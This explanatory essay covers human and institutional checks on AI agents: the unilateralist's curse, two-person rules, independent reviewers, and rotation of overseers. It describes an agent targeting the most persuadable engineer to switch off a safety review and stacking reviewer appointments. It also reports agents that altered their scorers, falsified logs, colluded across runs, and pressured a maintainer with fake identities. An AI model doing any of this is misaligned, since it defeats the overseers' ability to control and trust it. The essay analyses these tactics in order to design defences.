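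The people who decided to revise the commitment also stood to gain, because a pause would have been very expensive for Anthropic. They didn't need agreement from anyone outside the company's management and board, since the policy only required the board to consult the trust. Karnofsky says he cares about business goals only as a means of reducing risk, and he may well be right about what a pause would achieve. But because the conclusion suited the company, its leaders' belief in the argument is weaker evidence that the argument is right than it would be if the conclusion had hurt them.

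If Anthropic should continue because its rivals will, the same reasoning applies at every later threshold, however dangerous the models become. Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has a private document describing them, but he doubts that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule. If he is right that pausing alone would usually do harm, the lack of a stopping point is not a flaw in the argument. But it does mean that outsiders no longer have a stated point at which they can expect Anthropic to stop, unless it is clearly ahead.

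Finally, a company that was only learning from experience would probably find some of its rules too loose and others too strict. Anthropic did tighten the policy in places, adding a threshold in March 2025 and giving the trust more power over outside reviews in April 2026. But most of the lasting additions concern what Anthropic must publish and who may review it, while the rules that could have stopped it from training or releasing a model became weaker. The March 2025 threshold was expected to require security against states, but less than a year later Anthropic moved that requirement to its list of recommendations for the industry.

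## When any one person can loosen a safeguard

Anthropic's leaders needed the board's approval to drop the pause, but a control inside a laboratory may be much easier to remove. Suppose the laboratory with the network review has given 20 engineers permission to switch it off, so that someone is always available if the review software breaks. All 20 read the agent's memo. Even if each engineer independently has only a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly convinced to end the review, the chance that at least one switches it off is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent.

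### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem that arises when each of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each decides by their own judgement whether it would do good. If the action is harmful, having more people makes it more likely that one of them will overrate it enough to go ahead. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did so, expecting a few rabbits to do little harm, and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

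In the paper's model, an action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N people forms an estimate V + d, where d is a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. One person correctly holds back from a harmful action with probability F(−V), so the chance that at least one of the N goes ahead is:

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the action's true value is −1, one person acts wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 50 per cent in a group of four and 97 per cent in a group of 20.

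The estimates in this model are as likely to be too low as too high, and everyone means well. The average of the 20 estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the action goes ahead if the highest one is above zero. The highest of 20 tends to be further above the truth than the highest of four. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item wins it and pays too much.

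Letting more people act helps very little when the action is good, since someone would probably have taken it anyway. Suppose again that 10 of 100 proposals are right, and that each engineer finds 90 per cent of the right ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones convincing. One engineer deciding alone would make 9 right changes and 4 or 5 wrong ones. If any of the 20 engineers could make a change alone, together they would make all 10 right changes and about 58 wrong ones.

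The table gives the chance that at least one person wrongly loosens a control.

| People with permission | Each has a 1% chance of error | Each has a 5% chance | Each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99% |

Taking permissions away can therefore reduce the risk more than training. If training halved each engineer's chance of error to 2.5 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 20 switched off the review would still be about 40 per cent. Leaving only five engineers with permission, and training none of them, would cut it to 23 per cent.

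These figures assume that the engineers make their mistakes independently. Colleagues with similar backgrounds who read the same memo will often make the same mistake, which weakens the curse. If the memo convinced everyone or no one, the chance would be 5 per cent however many people had permission. The true figure for 20 engineers is probably somewhere between 5 and 64 per cent.

### Choosing whom to approach

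An agent that wants the review gone can improve its odds by choosing which engineer to persuade. Suppose one of the 20 engineers has a 50 per cent chance of being wrongly convinced and the other 19 have a 2.6 per cent chance each. The average is still 5 per cent, so a memo to an engineer picked at random would work one time in 20, while a memo to the most easily convinced engineer would work half the time. The agent might identify that person from past approvals or from complaints about how slow the review is.

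If one engineer refuses to loosen the review, the agent can write to the next, so sending several memos also works better with 20 readers than with one. If each of the 20 engineers received three memos, and every memo had an independent 5 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 95 per cent.

Because the agent chooses who reads the memo, the colleague who would have spotted the missing estimate of harm may never see it. A laboratory could reduce the agent's advantage by requiring that every proposal to loosen a control, and any refusals, go to a list that all the engineers can read. The twelfth engineer to receive the memo would then know that eleven others had turned it down.

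### The changes to Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI has twice said that someone changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without approval. A system prompt is a set of instructions that applies to every conversation. In February 2025, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, responded that an employee had "pushed the change without asking" and that the company had reversed it (quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, by the software developer Willison, quotes a since-deleted post in which Babuschkin added that the employee had thought the change would help. If so, it is a simple example of the unilateralist's curse. VentureBeat reported that a former xAI engineer publicly asked whether people could really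 change the prompt without review.

Someone changed Grok's prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The next day, xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had circumvented the existing code review, which is supposed to check changes before they take effect. The company restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

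The company did not say who made the change, why, or how they got past the review. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributes it to an employee, which the promised checks also suggest. Without knowing the motive, outsiders can't tell whether this was another well-meaning mistake or deliberate sabotage. The change added a bad instruction to Grok and, as far as anyone outside xAI knows, did not remove a safeguard. But someone who can add an instruction without review can probably delete one the same way.

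xAI did set up a public collection of its prompts. In July, however, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler, as CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted* reported. The company blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people, and Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published history. He called xAI's manual publishing inadequate and suggested that each new prompt appear automatically when the company starts using it. Even a complete history would not prove that anyone had reviewed a change beforehand, so outsiders still don't know whether the additional checks work.

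Grok can also be changed in ways that a prompt review would not catch. The Decoder reports that by April 2025 Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspects that xAI had retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way. A laboratory that wants to prevent one person from changing a model alone has to control all of these routes.

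### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group can be expected to act neither too often nor too rarely. They call this the principle of conformity. The paper describes three ways to achieve it, and each would require something different from an engineer who is sure the network review is pointless.

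In collective deliberation, the engineer shares the evidence and their reasoning with the other 19 before changing the review. Someone may know a fact that the memo left out. But discussion takes time and may not produce agreement, and sometimes the information is too dangerous to share. Passing the memo around could also convince everyone else. The engineer could avoid this by asking colleagues to examine the logs and write down their own conclusions before reading the memo.

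Under meta-rationality, the engineer should become less sure. Their decision matters only if nobody else would switch off the review, so they should ask what they would believe if everyone else had considered switching it off and declined. Sensible bidders at auctions lower their bids for the same reason. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but one of two people should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and one of four should require at least 1, which is as large as a typical error.

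Given the figures above, a proposal that convinces one engineer has a 67 per cent chance of being right. If an equally capable colleague has independently studied it and is not convinced, the chance drops to 17 per cent, and with two such colleagues it is about 2 per cent. Colleagues who have never seen the proposal provide no such evidence, so an engineer whom an agent contacts privately has none. Even with that evidence, Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this kind of calculation.

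Under moral deference ("comply in action, defy in thought", as the paper puts it), the engineer may still believe that the review is pointless but leaves the decision to the group or to someone it has chosen. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because only one person's error would then matter, instead of any of 20 people's. More sensibly, the engineer could follow the laboratory's existing procedure or ask for a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, they could choose to act only if they expect most of the others would agree. American microbiologists deferred to a group decision in 1974 by suspending research on recombinant DNA until a conference could discuss its safety. The conference, held at Asilomar in February 1975, agreed on guidelines.

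Deferring to a group vote suits a laboratory best, because it works even for engineers who cannot see how they might be wrong. But the vote's reliability depends on how likely each voter is to be wrong. If each of the 20 engineers independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly convinced, a majority will almost never be wrong. If a more persuasive memo raises that chance to 60 per cent, a majority will be wrong about 76 per cent of the time, which is worse than letting one engineer decide.

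Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among only those able to act may favour action, since people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it. Similarly, the engineers who most disliked the review may have been the most eager to get permission to switch it off. The laboratory should therefore let security staff vote as well. It should still remove permissions where it can, because an engineer who feels certain may treat this case as an exception to the principle.

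### Whether history favours acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle might have done harm in the past, because lone dissenters began much of what people now regard as progress. In an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas call it embarrassing that the principle seems to tell Galileo to obey the Church. They reply that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures. Past societies may also have been too deferential, a bias that the curse partly corrected. If people are still too deferential, removing only the curse could make things worse.

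*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the habit of going along with others still hold people back, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. In areas that need special care, such as weapons technology, the author thinks people already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor problem.

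However, two of the people in the post's examples acted out of caution. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor, got his colleagues to disinfect their hands. Their cases are good reasons to let one person prevent something dangerous, but not to let one person remove a protection. Altruists are also a much bigger problem when an AI agent can search for the one who is easiest to convince. The post's demand for evidence of specific harms is fair, though. A laboratory could meet it by restricting only controls whose removal might do serious damage and leaving engineers free to change the rest.

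A commenter on the post adds that agreement is better evidence when people have reached it independently. If 20 engineers all follow one respected colleague, their vote is little better evidence than that colleague's opinion alone. Pressure to think alike would therefore weaken the group's judgement, which is a good reason to prefer that people defer only in how they act.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions already deal with many cases. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangerous ones. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he counted future AI as all three. By his reasoning, engineers should feel free to propose ending the network review even if they are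 probably wrong, provided someone else will test the proposal, but there is no such later stage when an engineer can switch the review off directly.

### Acting alone to stop or report

When more people can act alone, it is more likely that someone will, which is dangerous for loosening a control but useful for stopping the agent. Suppose the agent starts to leak confidential data, and each engineer independently has a 10 per cent chance of noticing and pausing it. One engineer would probably miss the leak, but there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 would catch it. More engineers would also raise more false alarms. If each of the 20 had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly pausing a harmless agent, the chance of at least one mistaken pause would again be 64 per cent. A mistaken pause usually wastes a few hours of work, which is much less harmful than a leak, though it could be serious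 if it interrupted an urgent security fix.

The laboratory has to define stopping carefully. An agent might correctly report that the review software exposes reviewers' passwords and urge an engineer to stop the review at once. Stopping the review would loosen a control, even if the engineer thought of it as an emergency stop. The engineer could instead block all the agent's outside traffic until someone fixes the software.

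Reporting a problem leaves the control as it is and lets other people judge. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought doing so would be wrong, so the principle of conformity seems to condemn him. The paper suggests that a wider vote, including members of the public, might have supported him. A better answer, from a comment on the LessWrong post, is that the papers exposed the conduct of many of those officials. The argument about the curse depends on everyone trying to judge the common good, and people are unlikely to do that impartially when the report is about them.

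Some of the later allegations against xAI concern its management. The Independent's *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* describes a *Washington Post* investigation in which former employees alleged that Musk's push for more users led the company to cut Grok's safeguards against sexual content. They also said that the safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a lawsuit in which the engineer Devin Kim claims that xAI fired him shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. No court has ruled on his claim. If the allegations are true, requiring employees to get approval would not have protected the safeguards, because the people who could approve changes wanted the safeguards removed. A safe way for employees to report to an outside body might have helped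 more.

Reporting a danger can itself do permanent damage. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. One of them mentions it at a conference, against the wishes of the rest. So a laboratory could let any engineer go to a regulator without permission, but require approval before anyone publishes instructions for an attack.

### When any one person can block a change

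Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If all 20 engineers had to approve ending the network review, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a good change, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would block it. Under the principle of conformity, a lone objector should consider giving way, since the most pessimistic of 20 people is probably too pessimistic.

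If each of the 20 engineers had a veto over adding a new filter, the agent could also block it by convincing just one of them that it was unnecessary. So it should take one person to tighten a control and more than one to loosen it, but far fewer than 20. With two approvers, the chance of wrongly blocking a good change would be about 10 per cent.

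## Two-person rules and separation of duties

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part before an action can happen. Separation of duties divides a task so that whoever proposes or makes a change cannot also approve it. If a laboratory requires two people to end its network review, it can let 20 engineers repair the review software without any one of them being able to end the review alone.

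Under a two-person rule, any two engineers could end the review together, even if one had brought the agent's memo to the other. Under separation of duties, an engineer could propose ending it, but only someone with a different job, such as a member of the security team, could approve.

### Weapons, files and invoices

The best-known two-person rules concern nuclear weapons. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* says the aim is to ensure that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. Under the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), units marked out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people had to be present for any task. It was a violation for someone alone in a zone to have an opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they touched nothing.

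Each member of a two-person team had to know the safety requirements of the task, be able to spot a wrong act promptly, and take immediate steps to stop it. Two people who had only interim certification could not form a team, and the person controlling entry to a zone could not team up with someone inside it. Teams could depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatened people or the weapon, but a war exercise did not count as an emergency.

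The same instruction also separated duties. Two-person teams installed the seals that reveal tampering, but other people had to store the unused seals and account for them. A team that secretly broke a seal would therefore have had trouble getting a replacement.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended the two-key idea for computers under the name "separation of privilege". When different people, organisations or programs hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the lock. The same reasoning applies to a persuasive and truthful memo, although it is none of those three things, provided the memo has to persuade each keyholder separately.

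Saltzer and Schroeder also describe how someone might get around such a lock. To find out whether a user can read a file, one has to check whether he has permission, can change the permissions, or can change who may change them. In the laboratory, an engineer who can add accounts to the list of approvers can supply both approvals alone, so changing the list should also take two people.

The computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson made separation of duties central to their 1987 model of data integrity, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy. In the Clark-Wilson model, staff can change important records only by running certified procedures, and the system lists who may run which procedure on which records. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Likewise,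 a company might have one employee authorise an order, another record the delivery and another authorise payment, so that stealing requires a conspiracy. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random for some operations, so that conspirators cannot count on being chosen together.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies separation of duties to the documents that an organisation's AI agents rely on, such as its spending policies. Agents can read only published documents. In the specification's "governed mode", every new document starts as a draft, and someone other than the author must approve it, even if the author has authority to approve other people's documents. The software enforces this rule whenever a program requests a change to a document's status, so tampering with the user interface does not bypass it.

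A laboratory that copied this rule would need to close some gaps. Governed mode is off by default, and a one-line change to the settings turns it on. If turning it off is as easy, anyone who can edit the settings can escape the rule. The rule also compares identities, typically email addresses, so one person with two accounts could satisfy it. Sulpovar and colleagues leave impersonation to future work and do not try to prevent an approver from publishing misinformation. Their experiments tested whether agents received the right documents, not whether second approvers catch mistakes.

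### What a second engineer adds

Suppose again that 20 engineers have read the agent's memo, and that each independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly convinced. When any one of them could switch off the review, the chance that someone would was 64 per cent. If it takes any two of them, the chance is:

1 − 0.95^20 − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 ≈ 0.26

That is a big improvement, but 26 per cent is still high, because an engineer who is convinced can look for an ally among 19 colleagues. Suppose the laboratory instead sends each engineer's proposal to a freshly assigned reviewer from outside the group, who judges it independently and also has a 5 per cent chance of error. Each engineer then brings about a wrongful change with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, and the chance that any of the 20 does so is:

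1 − (1 − 0.0025)^20 ≈ 0.05

The table adds some less favourable cases.

| Who has to agree | Chance of a wrongful change |
|---|---|
| Any one of the 20 engineers | 64% |
| Any two of the 20 engineers | 26% |
| One engineer and an assigned, independent reviewer | 5% |
| One engineer and any of three reviewers, tried in turn | 13% |
| One engineer and a reviewer who has a 50% chance of following the engineer's lead | 40% |
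| Any number of people, if the memo convinces all of them or none | 5% |

In the last case, the risk is 5 per cent whether the laboratory requires one approval or ten. Real colleagues probably fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement, and the laboratory can influence how independent they are.

How much a second person helps depends on who picks them, what they have heard before they decide, and whether they can refuse without penalty. An engineer who picks the reviewer will tend to pick someone sympathetic. A reviewer who has heard a respected colleague praise the memo arguing for a change is no longer judging it independently. A reviewer who expects a refusal to damage their career may approve a change they think is wrong.

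The laboratory could choose a reviewer at random for each proposal and let a refusal stand unless new evidence appears. A single permanent reviewer would do slightly better in the calculation, at about 3 per cent, if a memo that failed to convince them once would fail every time. But the agent would know whose opinions to study.

A second approval also blocks some good changes, about 10 per cent of them if each person wrongly opposes 5 per cent.

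### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the second nurse hears the answer and confirms it.

The difference between independent and primed checks seems to matter a great deal. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues studied 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on children's wards. The nurses almost always carried out the double-checks that the hospital required, but rarely did so independently. Compared with a single nurse checking alone, primed checks did not reduce errors or make them less serious. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, likewise points out that a recorded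 double-check may not have been independent, and that nurses often follow the rule inconsistently.

When nurses double-checked without having to, however, errors were less likely and less serious, as the charity Patient Safety Learning notes in its summary of the study. Perhaps people check better when they see a reason to. But the nurses who chose to check may have been more careful or less busy, so the checks may not explain the difference.

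The wider evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies, 10 of them observational. According to PSNet, a US government patient safety site, only three were of high quality, and only one of those found fewer errors with double-checking. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The researchers behind that comparison doubted that so small a difference mattered to patients.

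Double-checking also takes a lot of time. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes in the Westbrook study, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses, according to the abstract reproduced on the nursing site IVTeam. If 1,000 double-checks prevent 0.86 errors, as in the older comparison, preventing one error takes about 124 hours of checking. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from different hospitals, which may have counted errors differently. Whether the time is well spent depends on how much harm the errors would have done. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices agrees that the studies are poor, but argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* for continuing to use independent checks selectively.

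Nurses give sensible reasons for taking shortcuts in double-checks. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that primed checking had become a way to get the two required signatures. The researchers called the process "performative at best". The wards were short of staff and time, and one nurse asked why she should repeat every step for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff looked for planted errors and hazards, the typical participant performed only one of the seven double-check steps.

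A reviewer who has seen 10,000 clean network requests could easily feel as that nurse did. If the reviewer reads the agent's memo and a colleague's note recommending approval before signing, the check is primed. To make it independent, the reviewer would have to judge the agent's logs before seeing either document. That might take a day, so the laboratory should require it only for controls whose loss could do serious damage. If the laboratory required it for every small change, reviewers would soon start signing without looking.

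The hospital studies are better evidence about how people check than about how well they resist arguments. The second nurse can usually work out the right dose, and many mistakes are slips that nobody tries to defend. An overseer reading the memo has to make a judgement while the agent argues for one side.

### Pairs who fail together

Two nurses checking a dose both want the patient to get the right amount, but two members of a research group may both want the network review to end because it slows their work.

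Experiments on dishonesty suggest that a shared interest can make pairs behave worse than individuals. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had one player roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. Both earned money only if their reports matched. Pairs reported matches 48 per cent more often than people who rolled and reported alone, and almost twice as often as pairs in which lying benefited only the other player.

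In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Jan Schickora tested a common anti-bribery rule that requires two officials to agree on a decision. Pairs in his experiment behaved more corruptly than people deciding alone. Their messages suggest this happened because talk about profit crowded out concern for the people the decision would hurt.

The players in these experiments knew they were cheating, whereas an overseer convinced by the memo thinks ending the review is right. The experiments therefore can't show how often a pair would accept a bad argument in good faith. But they are evidence against choosing both approvers from the group that would benefit, even if everyone in it is usually honest.

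*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, gives other reasons for caution and argues that more guards can make nuclear sites less secure. Each new guard might be the insider who helps an attacker. Guards may pay less attention because they expect others to notice a threat, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

The second of these effects could cancel the benefit of a second approver. Suppose an engineer deciding alone would be wrongly convinced 5 per cent of the time. If two engineers each read less carefully because they rely on the other, and each is wrongly convinced 23 per cent of the time, both will be wrong about 5.3 per cent of the time (0.23² ≈ 0.053). The laboratory would then be using two people to make a slightly worse decision than one would make alone. It can make this less likely by having each approver record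 separate reasons, so that neither can simply rely on the other. A simple answer to Sagan's worry about insiders is to let a new approver approve other people's proposals but not switch off the review.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The 2024 attack on XZ Utils showed the risk of letting an outsider influence who the second person is. XZ Utils is a free file-compression tool included in many versions of Linux. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes. In 2022, other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that this was an unpaid hobby project and that his mental health had limited what he could do. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including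 the authority to publish new versions.

In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor that could have let its owner take control of some computers running Linux. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March because logins on his test system took about half a second too long. By then, only a few mostly experimental versions of Linux had adopted the affected releases.

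Sharing the work with a second maintainer was reasonable, and the complaints about speed were partly true. But the people applying the pressure seem to have wanted a particular candidate in the job. The agent that AISI caught pressing an open-source maintainer in July 2026 also used invented identities, though that maintainer refused. An agent in the laboratory wouldn't need false identities. It could write accurate memos about slow proposal approvals until the laboratory appointed more reviewers, then recommend an engineer whose past decisions it liked. So those who need approvals should not choose the approvers, and pressure to appoint someone quickly is a reason to examine the candidates more carefully.

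A second reviewer also has to examine what will run. The instructions that activated the XZ backdoor were in the packaged releases but not in the public source code, so someone who reviewed every change to the source would have missed them. In the laboratory, a reviewer might approve a harmless description of a change while the software applies a different one. The software should accept only the exact version the reviewer approved.

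### Outside evaluators

Someone outside the company would have less to gain from loosening its controls. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. These evaluators could serve as the second person only if they can block a decision rather than just report on it.

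The outside reviewers that AI companies have announced can only look and report. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that no laboratory has yet described anyone outside the company who can stop anything. Amodei pointed to bank supervision as a model, but the paper argues that his plan leaves out what makes bank supervisors effective. The bank does not control the supervisor's pay, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the strongest orders can freeze a product or block a dividend. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in more review, but anyone can check the companies' announcements to see whether these powers are missing.

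Reporting still has some value. An evaluator who sees that the laboratory is about to end the network review can ask for the test results, and a manager who has to answer may reconsider. But if the manager finds the memo convincing, the evaluator can only object, so reporting does not amount to a two-person rule.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a pool to which all the laboratories contribute, so that no laboratory pays its own evaluators. The evaluators could raise a concern with a named manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. They could also halt a few specified actions, such as releasing a model above a certain capability or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. The laboratories could agree to this by contract, without waiting for a law. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company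 facing a halt that would waste years of work might withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere.

People with the power to stop something may also fail to use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. An embedded evaluator might hold back because they would depend on the laboratory for information and might hope to work there later. Evaluators could also refuse too often if people would blame them for approving a change that went wrong but never for blocking a good one.

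A laboratory could start much more narrowly by requiring an outside evaluator's approval to loosen a short list of controls, including the network review. The evaluator could not stop a training run, so the company would risk far less than if the evaluator had a general power to halt its work. When Anthropic revised its pause commitment, its board could approve the change after only consulting the company's trust. If the policy had required an outsider's approval, Anthropic would have needed to persuade someone who would not have lost money in a pause. To avoid delaying urgent fixes, the laboratory would need an evaluator on call, and could let engineers block the agent's outside traffic while they waited.

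### AI reviewers

Human reviewers are expensive and slow, so a laboratory may want an AI system to give the second approval. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed programs to hold the keys, and software at least doesn't get tired. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, warnings from a second model also protected people, but they hindered some honest requests.

A copy of the agent that wrote the memo is not an independent reviewer, even under a different account name. It would probably overlook the same missing facts, and the agent could test drafts on itself until one worked. A model from another company might make different mistakes, but it could still share training data and habits of reasoning with the agent. The two might also cooperate. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that agents in OpenAI's tests between May and July 2026 communicated across runs that were supposed to be separate,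 altered the program that scored them, and falsified their own activity logs. A laboratory would have to prevent the agent from contacting the reviewer except through the proposal, and from changing the reviewer's instructions or records.

The laboratory could then estimate how independent the AI reviewer is by giving it and the engineers the same set of memos, some of them wrong, and comparing their mistakes. The reviewer's overall error rate is not enough, because it does not show how often the reviewer fails on the same memos that fool people. Suppose it approves only 5 per cent of all wrong proposals, but half of those that have already convinced an engineer. Adding it would then halve an engineer's chance of causing a wrongful change, whereas independent errors would have cut that chance by a factor of 20. Even a good result would hold only for memos like those in the test, and an agent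 that learned how the reviewer worked might write different ones.

Until a laboratory has such evidence, it would be safer to let an AI reviewer refuse a loosening than to count its approval as one of the two required. If its approval counted, an agent that could reliably satisfy the reviewer would need to persuade only one person, as it did before the two-person rule. If the reviewer could only refuse, the agent would still have to persuade two people, and a mistaken refusal would leave the network review running until someone examined the reviewer's reasons.

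## Rotation and recusal of overseers

An approver who is independent when appointed may not stay that way. Someone who reads an agent's requests every day for two years may come to like it or rely on it, and may then judge its memo about ending the network review more kindly than a stranger would. A laboratory can respond with rotation, moving every overseer to other work after a set time. It can also use recusal, where an overseer steps aside from a single decision because of a known conflict, such as a bonus that depends on the agent's output. Rotation suits attachment that grows slowly, because it applies to everyone and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Recusal can deal with a conflict on the day someone discovers it.

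### Attachment to AI systems

Most people who use chatbots don't seem to become attached to them, but some heavy users do. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. They compared a random sample of ChatGPT voice mode users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Power users reported slightly more distress when the model's voice or personality changed. They were also slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did.

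Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, who had worked together on that study, also ran a trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of topic. People who talked for longer each day ended up more emotionally dependent, meaning they felt they needed the chatbot and disliked being separated from it. But they chose how long to talk, so dependence may have caused the longer use. The trial can't show the effect of having a chatbot at all, because every group had one. Dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

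Impersonal work may not protect overseers from dependence. Among participants who had to discuss impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology, dependence rose more steeply with daily use than among those who could talk about anything.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In early 2026 it announced that it would retire the model that February (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026). *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes people writing in Japanese and English who compared the change to losing a friend or companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found this kind of attachment in 27 per cent of 1,482 posts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and classed 11 per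 cent of them as collective action.

People who post about losing a model are not typical users, so these percentages don't measure how common attachment is. They do show that some attached people will campaign against a developer's decision about a model, and an attached overseer may have a vote on such a decision. None of these studies included professional evaluators or laboratory staff, who know more about how the systems work and whose job is to find fault. But staff may spend hours a day with one system, while trial participants averaged about five minutes. A laboratory could ask its reviewers every few months how they would feel if the agent were gone tomorrow, and compare their answers with how many planted bad requests they catch.

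### Auditors

American rules limit a company's lead audit partner to five years in the role. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, uses a regulator's data to study the effects. The sample covered 3,300 companies and 2,385 mandatory rotations over seven years, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audit quality did not decline as partners neared the end of their terms, and there was little sign of a benefit from new partners' fresh perspective. Audits took more hours just after a rotation, while fees fell.

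This is evidence against expecting much from rotation, but the limit may still be useful. Partners might get worse after ten or fifteen years, which the study could not observe because the rule doesn't let them stay that long. They may also be more careful because they know a successor will soon look at the same accounts. Gipper told CFO Dive that audit firms prepare for the change by having the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one. Shadowing preserves expertise, but the newcomer may also adopt the old partner's opinion of the client.

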